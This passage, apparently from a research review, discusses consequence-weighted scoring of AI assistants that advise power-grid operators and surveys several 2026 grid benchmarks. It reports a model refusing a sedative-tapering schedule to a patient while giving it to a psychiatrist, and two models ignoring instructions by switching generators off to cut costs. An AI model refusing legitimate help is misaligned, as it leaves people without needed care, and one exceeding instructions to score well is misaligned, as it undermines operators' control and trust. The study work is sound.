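Limiting the chance of a large loss avoids most of these difficulties, because a probability stays between 0 and 1 however heavy the tail is. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) explains that this probability carries the same information as a quantile, which gives the size of the loss for a fixed probability rather than the probability for a fixed size.

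Karangelos and colleagues' main rule for running a grid is that the chance of a loss above a chosen severity must stay below a small threshold. Among the plans that satisfy this rule, the operator chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy* (2018) plans maintenance in a similar way. Its schedules must keep the share of single failures that the grid survives above a minimum and the load shed below a maximum, each with a stated probability.

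Applying the limit to advice solves the false-alarm problem. Suppose a utility won't accept more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing over 100 MW during a job. Both versions of "A line can be taken out now" and the false-safe error break that limit, but the false alarm doesn't. The test can therefore report the three dangerous errors as breaches and use money only to rank errors that stay within the limit.

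The limit has to apply to the physical result, though, not to the text. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a method that keeps the share of invalid answers among those a user sees below a set level. That guarantee would be useful, but it ignores how serious the errors are. Mohandas also defines a weighted cost for different violations, but the limit doesn't use it. An assistant could meet a 1% limit whether its errors were all wrong standard numbers or all false-safe errors.

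*Real-Time Risk Analysis with Optimization Proxies* (2023) calculates a tail average, a probability of failure and a monetary cost for the same grid. Reporting several figures is sensible for AI advice too, because choosing only one decides much of the ranking in advance.

### The argument for weighting

The case for a consequence-weighted score rests on four premises.

1. An advisory error should count by the harm it can be expected to do.
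2. Missed dangers and needless warnings can go on one scale.
3. An error that changes nothing on the grid has no physical weight.
4. A test of practical size can estimate the weights.

If these premises hold, a utility should prefer the weighted score to an error count when deciding what an assistant may advise on. There is a serious objection to each premise.

Averaging expected harm over operating states largely prevents a model's score from depending on the grid conditions when it happened to give advice. An assistant that says "A line can be taken out now" is right at 90 MW but causes a blackout at 240 MW, although it may have used the same faulty reasoning in both cases. With averaging, the weight measures the harm the model's usual advice would cause across a typical year rather than on one evening.

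Nuclear regulators make the same distinction. NRC (2000) explained that the significance of an event is the chance of core damage given the conditions at the time. The significance of a plant's mistake is its effect averaged over all the accidents that might have begun while the equipment was faulty. A plant can therefore get a bad grade even if no accident began during that period.

The weighted score still depends partly on luck, because the same assistant will score lower at a utility with plenty of spare lines than at one without them. This is useful to the utility, which wants to know the risk on its own grid, but it would be unfair in a public ranking of models. The plain error rate should therefore appear beside the weighted score, and anyone comparing models should use the same operating states for all of them.

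If a single scale for warnings and misses counts only lost demand, an assistant can get a perfect score by warning about everything. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) provides medical examples of what one-sided penalties may encourage. It scored models separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions in 60 invented cases.

In one of these cases, somebody has a ten-day supply of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded replies. When a psychiatrist presented the same problem, it gave a schedule every time. Gringras argues that refusing is a model's best strategy if its training punishes harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all. The cases were designed to put safety and helpfulness in conflict, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary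 use.

The remedy is to penalize each needless warning by the cost of the fuel it wastes. Suppose the town has 1,000 eight-hour shifts, with demand at 240 MW in 50 of them. An assistant that always advises starting the generator would waste $16,000 in each of the other 950 shifts, or $15.2 million in total. One that always says the town is safe would cost a net $640,000 across the 50 dangerous shifts. The penalty therefore stops the assistant that always warns from scoring best, but on cost alone the one that never warns would look excellent. It fails only because it breaks the limit on the chance of a large loss in all 50 dangerous shifts.

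The charge is a choice, and its size can change the ranking. Lei and colleagues give a model 1 point for a correct answer, subtract the question's cost L for a wrong one, and subtract a fixed charge C for refusing a question it could have answered. Answering is then worthwhile when the probability p of being right satisfies

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With the usual penalty of 2 for not answering, a model should answer if it is at least 73% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, and at least 97% sure when that penalty is 100. The ranking of 20 models hardly changed when the penalty for not answering was between 0.5 and 4, but it began to change noticeably at 8 and was very different at 16 and above.

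Refusals also had a large effect on the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, yet Gemini scored higher overall, 0.82 against 0.73. Much of its advantage came from declining 92% of the questions that had no proper answer, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A grid test should likewise publish its ranking at several penalties for a false alarm. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for corrective actions so that an assistant can't score well by adjusting generators more than necessary.

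The third premise gives a wrong standard number a weight of zero. An engineer might well object that the error still reveals incompetence. The assistant may be using an old edition of the manual, and could next rely on it to permit adjusting a transformer that the current edition forbids operators to touch.

There is some evidence that small errors weakly predict severe ones. Wang's predictions from easy questions got the number of severe errors wrong, but they did better at ranking the 21 models, with a correlation of 0.44.

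This is a good reason to keep an unweighted count, but it doesn't justify giving an incorrect standard number a physical weight it doesn't have. If the assistant really has an old manual, a thorough test will also include a question about the transformer, and the dangerous answer will get its own weight there. The unweighted count is most valuable for whatever the test leaves out. Nuclear regulators also separate the two. The NRC doesn't grade minor deficiencies by risk, but under its rules the grading doesn't excuse a plant from complying with the requirements.

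The fourth premise has a statistical problem because most of the weight comes from rare cases. Suppose 5% of operators' questions are asked at 240 MW, and for 2% of those questions, an assistant wrongly says that a line can be taken out. A random sample of 100 questions then has a less than 10% chance of including this error, compared with 87% if all 100 are asked at 240 MW.

Testers should therefore divide the operating states into groups, or strata, test the dangerous ones heavily, and then scale each result by how often that state occurs. If the assistant makes the error twice in 100 questions at 240 MW, the estimated contribution is

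0.05 × 0.02 × 239.28 = 0.24 MW per question

The 95% interval for the true error rate is 0.24% to 7%, so the interval for the contribution is about 0.03 to 0.84 MW. The upper end is nearly 30 times the lower, which is uncomfortably wide, but reporting a single figure would hide that uncertainty. The interval does not include uncertainty about the cascade simulator, which would widen it further.

Wu and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling their own results 10,000 times within strata. This works well when errors are fairly common, but it fails if the assistant makes no errors in the dangerous state. Resampling can't produce an error that isn't in the sample, so the interval would run from zero to zero. With no errors in 100 questions, an error rate of 3% is still plausible, and it would contribute 0.36 MW. When a test finds no errors, the results should include how large a contribution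 it could have missed.

Reporting the weight separately for small, medium and large blackouts would also help a utility see whether an assistant's score comes from many small losses or from one large simulated blackout that a different simulator might not reproduce. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* separates the risk from equipment failures in this way.

Even with good replies to all four objections, grid operators may be slow to adopt the score. Karangelos and colleagues write that researchers have proposed probabilistic replacements for the N-1 rule since the 1970s, and that operators and regulators had accepted none of them. Karangelos and colleagues attribute this to poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who should pay, and the difficulty of proving a benefit to society. A score for advice should be easier to adopt because it doesn't replace any rule for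 running the grid, but it needs the same failure probabilities and prices for lost supply as those proposals.

### What another control room would need

A water network or a chemical plant could also use the method if it had a list of credible faults, limits that everyone accepts, a simulator checked against reality, and an agreed measure of loss. A grid has the first two because regulators require them. Even for a grid, the simulator and the measure of loss are weaker than these.

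A nuclear plant probably comes closest to having all four. Its engineers already use probabilistic risk analysis, which *Normative Engineering Risk Management Systems* (2013) describes as the study of low-probability, high-consequence events in complex systems. Core damage is an agreed loss, and the NRC's colour grades set accepted limits on added risk. But the NRC aims to finish its most serious gradings within 255 days, which is far too long for a test that a developer wants to repeat with every new model. An AI test would therefore need precomputed results for a large set of plant conditions.

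For water networks, obvious candidates for the list of faults include a failed pump, a burst main and a valve left closed. Engineers also have hydraulic simulators that calculate pressures and flows, much as a power flow calculation does for a grid. The main difference from a grid is storage. If an assistant wrongly advises shutting down a pump, a full tank may keep everyone supplied for hours, so a snapshot taken just after the mistake would show no harm. The simulation has to run until the tank would be empty, and the chance of catching the error in time is much higher than on a grid. Contamination is harder to fit in, since supplying a thousand homes with unsafe water is a very different loss from cutting off their supply.

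Chemical plants have the most developed method for listing faults. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen with no flow, reverse flow, too much pressure and so on. For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences and safeguards. This method suits advisory errors well because an engineer can translate "open the bypass valve" into "more flow" in a particular pipe, then look up the consequences and the safeguards that might catch the mistake.

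But a HAZOP usually describes consequences in words or broad classes, without simulating them. Simulators of normal production are common, but simulators of runaway reactions are difficult to validate because those conditions are difficult to test. Agreeing on a measure of loss is also difficult, because the worst outcomes are deaths.

Engineers typically do this kind of hazard analysis when they design a system, and the results then stay fixed. *ReSonAte* (2021) describes the usual sequence as finding the hazards, analysing their risk and reducing it to an acceptable level. It then proposes recalculating the remaining risk while the system is running, so that a driverless car could stop, or an underwater vehicle could surface, when the risk passes a threshold. Weighting advisory errors requires at least some of this recalculation. A HAZOP gives "more flow" one entry, though the same extra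 flow could be harmless when a vessel is half empty and dangerous when it is nearly full.

A plant with a good HAZOP but no simulator it trusts can still use part of the method. It can sort an assistant's errors into the severity classes its safety team already uses, count the errors in each class separately, and limit the number allowed in the worst class. It shouldn't average the classes into a single score, because nobody has established that one error in class 4 is as bad as two in class 2.

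## Tests that already score models by simulated physical effect

In 2026, several research groups published tests that apply a language model's choices to a simulated grid and score the physical result. None calculates a full consequence-weighted score, but together they cover much of it.

A test can run a simulator without scoring physical effects. Grid-Mind, the assistant that reported a 127 MW limit, runs N-1 studies and simulates the seconds after a fault. But Shamseldein's main scores measure whether it chose the right tool (84% of 50 scenarios) and read the request correctly (100%), and an assistant could do both and still misreport a dangerous result.

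### PowerAgentBench-SS

The closest existing test to a consequence-weighted score is PowerAgentBench-SS, from Mylonas and colleagues in June 2026. In it, a model must find dangerous double outages without enough time to test them all. The pilot uses the public 39-bus test grid, whose 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 possible pairs. It includes eight versions of the grid, with the same connections but different demand and generation. In each version, a model may test 80 pairs (7.7% of the total) and then submit a ranked list of 20.

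The model has six tools. One describes the grid. Two roughly rank the pairs, by how heavily loaded the lost lines were or by line outage distribution factors. A fourth runs a DC power flow for the pairs the model chooses, and each pair counts against the model's budget. The fifth shifts generation in advance to reduce overloads, and the last submits the answer. A hidden evaluator then calculates the severity of all 1,035 pairs and scores the submission against those results.

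The severity of a pair of outages is the sum of its overloads above the emergency ratings, plus a penalty if the pair splits the grid. Mylonas and colleagues call this a proxy. It leaves out voltage, reactive power, and any cascade past the first round of overloads. The penalty could also affect the scores a great deal, because 11 of the 46 single outages split this grid, so at least 440 of the 1,035 pairs do too. A fixed penalty would be the same no matter how many customers lose power.

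Four of the test's measures matter most for advice:

- Evidence-backed recall is the share of the 20 worst pairs that the model both tested and submitted.
- Severity regret is the severity of the worst pair minus that of the worst pair the model tested.
- The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs that the model failed to test and submit. The pilot counts the worst 5%, or 52 pairs, as dangerous.
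- Severity-weighted false negatives are the missed pairs' share of the dangerous pairs' total severity.

Suppose there are four dangerous pairs, with severities of 10, 5, 3 and 2. One model tests and submits the three milder pairs. Its false-safe rate is 25% because it misses one pair in four, but its severity-weighted figure is 50% because that pair has half the total severity. Another model tests and submits only the worst pair, so its false-safe rate is 75% and its severity-weighted figure is also 50%. If a model submits a pair based on a rough ranking, without testing it, both measures count the pair as missed.

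Mylonas and colleagues define these last two measures but leave them out of their results tables. The false-safe rate would have been hard to interpret because there are 52 dangerous pairs and the list holds only 20. Even a perfect submission misses 32, a rate of 62%. GPT-5.5 found six of the 20 worst pairs on average, so its rate must lie between 62% and 88%. Leaving a pair off a limited list is also different from declaring it safe. A better test of false-safe errors would ask the model whether specific pairs are safe and count the dangerous ones it calls safe.

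The table shows the published results for four language models, two simple screens and random choice.

| Method | Evidence-backed recall | Worst severity found, as a share of the true worst | Severity regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen by line loading | 0.519 | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.300 | 96% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.081 | 90% | 1.74 |
| Random choice | 0.079 | 93% | 1.22 |
| Command-R | 0.019 | 96% | 0.77 |
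| Mistral-Nemo | 0.013 | 83% | 3.05 |
| Screen by connections | 0 | 35% | 11.66 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than a screen it could have run with one of its own tools. If it had requested the ranking by line loading and tested the first 80 pairs, it would have found about half of the 20 worst. Its results varied widely between versions of the grid (average 0.300, standard deviation 0.214). The screen by connections, which uses only the map, found none of the 20 worst pairs.

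Qwen3.5 followed the ranking by distribution factors and did no better than chance. This is surprising because such rankings are very accurate for single outages. One possible reason is that the factors fail for pairs of outages that split the grid, which are the pairs that receive the penalty.

GPT-5.5 scored 96% in the third column, only slightly above the 93% from random choice. The most severe pairs are nearly equal on this scale, with a severity of about 17.9 for the worst and an average of 16.8 for the 20 worst, so finding almost any of them gives a high score. Weighting by severity would therefore change little in this pilot. It would probably matter much more if severity were measured as the demand lost in a cascade, because a few cases can then be far worse than the rest.

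Command-R did badly for a different reason. Its tests covered 13% of the 20 worst pairs, but it got almost no credit because it submitted a final answer in only one of the eight versions. That seems fair, since an operator can't act on a danger that the assistant finds but doesn't report.

None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by shifting generation. Only a script did, and it lowered the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by just 7.7%. The pilot therefore gives little evidence about how well a model would choose corrective actions.

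*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) combines eight families of tests into a benchmark of 519 tasks on grids of 4 to 9,241 buses. Fifteen of the tasks are single-outage screenings adapted from PowerAgentBench-SS. Half of the total score requires both a correct answer and a record showing that the system ran the required study on the required grid state. This would catch an assistant that got the right number by studying yesterday's grid. The score doesn't weight errors by severity. The researchers' own commercial system ranked first.

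### Repairing a faulty grid

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) directly tested corrective actions in 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three public grids with 14, 30 and 57 buses. The scenarios include overloads, voltage problems, line outages and cases where the power flow doesn't solve. Their system, GridDebugAgent, uses GPT-4o to inspect the grid, make a change and rerun an AC power flow, repeating this for up to 50 rounds. For comparison, a model without a simulator proposed one action, and a program applied it and ran the power flow once.

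| | Scenarios fully repaired | Limit violations before | Limit violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridDebugAgent | 17 of 39 | 497 | 237 |
| Model without tools | 3 of 39 | 497 | 475 |

GridDebugAgent repaired eight scenarios on the smallest grid, six on the next and three on the largest. This decline is discouraging for real grids, which have thousands of buses. GridDebugAgent's lead over the other model is hard to interpret because it had many attempts as well as a simulator. Testing a model with several attempts but no simulator would show how much each contributed.

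The weaker model's results are more informative about advice because they show what happens when somebody carries out a language model's suggestion without checking it. In 22 of the 39 scenarios, the suggestion either failed to reduce the number of violations or left a grid whose power flow didn't solve. The published totals don't separate useless suggestions from harmful ones.

Severity here is the number of violations, so a bus slightly above its voltage limit counts as much as one far above it. GridDebugAgent can also cut customers' demand, and the repair rate includes no penalty for doing so. Disconnecting half a town might remove every overload and count as a complete repair, whereas a consequence-weighted score would include the lost megawatts.

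### Missing the outage that has no solution

A September 2026 planning study shows that a model can rank contingencies sensibly by one measure and still miss the most dangerous ones. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four language models to find the most critical single-line outages in a synthetic 200-bus grid. The models chose which outages to simulate and had up to 20 rounds.

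All four models found the outage that raised generating costs the most, by 21.6%. But the grid also had at least two outages after which no generator schedule could meet demand within the limits. Operators facing such an outage would probably have to disconnect customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed both, while GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each found only one.

Konjicija and Peleš explain that the models put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. They also suspect that the models didn't test far enough down the list of loaded lines. Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm them because each model did the task only once, with the same prompt. If severity had been defined as the demand operators would have to cut, the word order wouldn't have mattered, because an outage with no workable schedule would rank above one that only costs money.

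The researchers conclude that all four models performed well overall. That seems too generous for this task, because getting the most expensive outage right doesn't make up for omitting one that could black out customers.

In another task in the same study, the models had to lower costs by adjusting generator output, although the schedule was already the cheapest available. Two models correctly reported that they had found no saving. The other two ignored the instruction and switched generators off, which cut costs by 35% and 37%. A score based on cost alone would have ranked them first. An engineer would need to repeat the N-1 study before accepting such a schedule, because a plant that is off may not start in time to replace one that fails.

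### Training a model on simulated voltages

Developers can also use simulated results to train a model. When a utility takes lines out of service in a planned power cut to prevent wildfires, disconnecting up to three more can sometimes relieve overloads and keep more customers supplied. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a small version of GPT-4.1 to choose those additional lines on the 118-bus test grid.

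In the first stage, the model learned to imitate an optimiser that minimises the cost of generation and load shed under DC power flow. In the second, the researchers sampled several plans from the model for each scenario, ran an AC power flow on each plan, and used 440 comparisons between plans to train the model to prefer the one with better voltages.

Before training, half of the model's plans left a grid whose AC power flow didn't solve. Chehade and Zhu report that this fell to 6.7% after the first stage of training and stayed there after the second. A small conventional neural network did slightly better, at 3.3%. These rates are consistent with a test set of 30 scenarios, with 15 failures before training, two after each stage and one for the neural network. The trained model and the neural network may therefore differ by only one scenario.

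The second stage did improve voltages in the typical scenario. But that comparison includes only scenarios where every trained method produced a solvable grid, so it leaves out any possible voltage collapses.

Another weakness of the voltage penalty is that, in these experiments, it adds up how far every bus is from its normal voltage, with no allowance for small deviations. Ten buses that are each 1% off count the same as one bus that is 10% off, which is the same masking problem the performance index has. This problem is more serious in training than in scoring, because the model learns to favour plans whose dangers the penalty underestimates.

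### PowerAgentBench-Dyn

The tests above compare settled states of the grid, while *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) simulates the first seconds after a fault. In its risk-screening task, a model receives ten possible short circuits lasting between 20 and 200 milliseconds. The model, which can look up similar past cases, estimates how severe each fault would be and picks three to simulate. It then tests ways of making the grid more stable.

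The severity S runs from 0 to 1:

S = 1 if the grid becomes unstable; otherwise S = ½ × low-voltage score + ½ × high-voltage score

The two scores measure how far and for how long voltages fall below 95% of normal or rise above 105%, averaged over all the buses. The worst of the ten faults made the grid unstable, so it scored 1. The next two worst scored 0.053 and 0.034. The worst fault lasted 160 milliseconds and two others lasted 200, so duration alone wouldn't have identified it.

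A run succeeded if the model picked the three worst faults, recognised the unstable one and tried only permitted remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small Qwen model failed every time. Most of Haiku's and Qwen's failures came from trouble operating the simulation software, not from misjudging the faults.

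For the second-worst fault, all five successful models understated the severity by 15% to 36%. They put the lowest voltage at 68% to 72% of normal, when it was 66%. Zhang and colleagues describe the errors as small, and the errors did not change the ranking. Averaging over all the buses can also hide a severe voltage drop at one of them, since a fault that pulled one bus down to 66% of its normal voltage scored just 0.053.

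As a remedy, the models could add up to two synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that support voltage without generating power. One condenser at the right bus stabilised the grid after the worst fault and cut the fault's severity from 1 to 0.084. Adding a second at one of the other buses raised the severity back to 0.93. Advice to install both would sound more cautious than advice to install one, and the problem would show up only in a simulation.

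In a second task, a language model tries to repair a simulated solar plant that starts with badly chosen control settings. It may change four of the settings in up to five attempts. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 fixed the plant in all ten runs and Haiku 4.5 in nine. The score measures the quality of the plant's model, not the harm from a wrong answer about the grid.

### How much of the score these tests cover

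| Test | What it simulates | What counts as severity | Does it test advice to a person? | Grid size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerAgentBench-SS | Double outages, DC power flow | Overloads plus a penalty for splitting the grid | No; it has an approval mode, but the pilot didn't use it | 39 buses |
| GridDebugAgent | Repairs, AC power flow | Number of limit violations | No | 14, 30 and 57 buses |
| Grid-planning study | Single outages, with the cheapest workable schedule after each | Extra cost, voltage violations or no workable schedule | No | 200 buses |
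| Tuned switching plans | Line switching, DC and AC power flow | Cost including load shed; distance from normal voltage | No | 118 buses |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn | Short circuits, dynamic simulation | Instability, or size and length of voltage violations | No; Zhang and colleagues plan approval steps | Probably 39 buses, from its line numbers |

Chehade and Zhu come closest to the full score's comparison of a wrong answer with a correct one. Their optimiser finds the best plan for each scenario, and its cost includes load shed, so the difference in cost between the model's plan and the best one is a simple version of the added loss. PowerAgentBench-SS also has a complete correct answer to compare with, but it doesn't measure severity as loss of supply. Rojas and colleagues compare the repaired grid with the faulty one, which measures an action against doing nothing.

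PowerAgentBench-SS is also the best of the five at varying the operating state while keeping the task fixed. It weights all eight versions of the grid equally, whereas a utility would weight each by how often operators ask about it. None of the tests multiplies severity by the probability of the outage or fault.

The largest gap in these tests is that they don't include a human operator. A program reads the model's output and either scores it or applies it to the simulated grid. The results can show how much harm a suggestion would do if an operator followed it, but not how often operators would follow it or notice the mistake.

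### Does any test use a cascade simulator?

No preprint up to November 2026 appears to run a language model's wrong advice through a cascade simulator and weight the error by the demand lost. Utilities or vendors may have done this without publishing it.

Biswas and Naeini's cascade-prediction study comes close to scoring models by simulated physical effect. Their best model, which combines a language model with a neural network for graphs, scored 0.92 at sorting cascades on the 300-bus grid into four size classes. But it recognised only 79% of the very large cascades, and it must have underestimated the other 21%, since there is no larger class. Very large cascades make up less than 5% of the data, so these mistakes barely affect the average score. The study also doesn't calculate what would happen if an operator believed the wrong prediction.

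Another near miss is Grid2Op, a simulator in which a controller has to keep a grid running over time. As *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains, lines that stay overloaded can disconnect, as in a cascade simulator. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a language model to propose switching actions in Grid2Op. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) uses a 14-bus version with four weeks of recorded demand, and after a blackout its score counts all demand in every remaining step as lost. This measures lost supply, but harshly, because it assumes that nobody restores power before the four weeks end. In the last two studies, the output controls the grid directly, so neither tests advice.

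The parts for a proper test already exist. Nazari and Varmazyari's cascade simulation runs on a grid with 39 buses and 46 lines, the same size as the one in PowerAgentBench-SS. A researcher could simulate all 1,035 double outages in each of the eight versions, 8,280 in total, and record the load shed in each. Severity-weighted false negatives would then be the share of the total load shed that came from outages a model had missed. The researcher could do something similar with Gao and colleagues' DC simulator on the 118-bus grid, where 67 of their 600 test cases lost at least 5% of demand. That is enough severe cases to compare models without a huge number of runs. Neither simulator would detect a cascade caused by high voltage.

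### Small public grids and confidential real ones

Public test grids let anyone repeat an experiment, but they are easier to search than real grids. A computer can test every double outage on a 46-component grid almost instantly, so the limit of 80 tests is artificial. A large region has 40 million pairs, of which 80 tests would cover one in every 500,000, and a search method that works on the small grid might find nothing there.

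Models may also remember the standard grids from their training data. To guard against this, Rojas and colleagues randomly changed the demand and generator settings in a separate power-flow experiment. Trashchenkov's benchmark goes further by creating new cases from a private random seed, so anyone can inspect the method but only the person running the test knows the cases. This protects the numerical values better than the grid's layout, because models may still recognize the connections.

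In *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026), two AI agents ran dynamic studies on a 2,000-bus synthetic grid laid out over Texas. The agents' own checks caught two errors, and the researchers caught six. An engineer still had to decide what to do about failed runs. Synthetic grids of any size contain only the faults their designers thought to include. The 2025 Iberian blackout resulted partly from protection settings that differed from the official requirements, and no public grid model would have reproduced those settings by accident.

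Real data would be better, but utilities have good reasons to withhold it. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the industry's dynamic models are confidential, and suggest anonymised or modified versions where possible. Removing names may not be enough if the grid can be recognised from its connections. Modifying the model protects the grid better, but could remove the weakness that made the grid worth testing.

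A utility could instead run the test on its own computers. PowerAgentBench-SS already separates the tools a model can use from the program that scores it, so an engineer could replace the public grid with a private one. A list of the dangerous outages that a model missed would also reveal the grid's weak points, so the utility could publish only totals. Outsiders would then have to trust the utility's severity calculations.

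Keeping the data private also restricts the choice of model. Rojas and colleagues point out that models a utility can run locally are suitable when operational data may not leave its network. In the PowerAgentBench-SS pilot, the three locally run models had evidence-backed recall of at most 0.081, while GPT-5.5, which ran on OpenAI's servers, reached 0.300. At least two of the local models were fairly small (12 and 35 billion parameters), so a utility with better hardware could probably narrow the gap. The utility should still test the model it will actually use, because a stronger model's public score would be a poor guide to the advice its operators receive.
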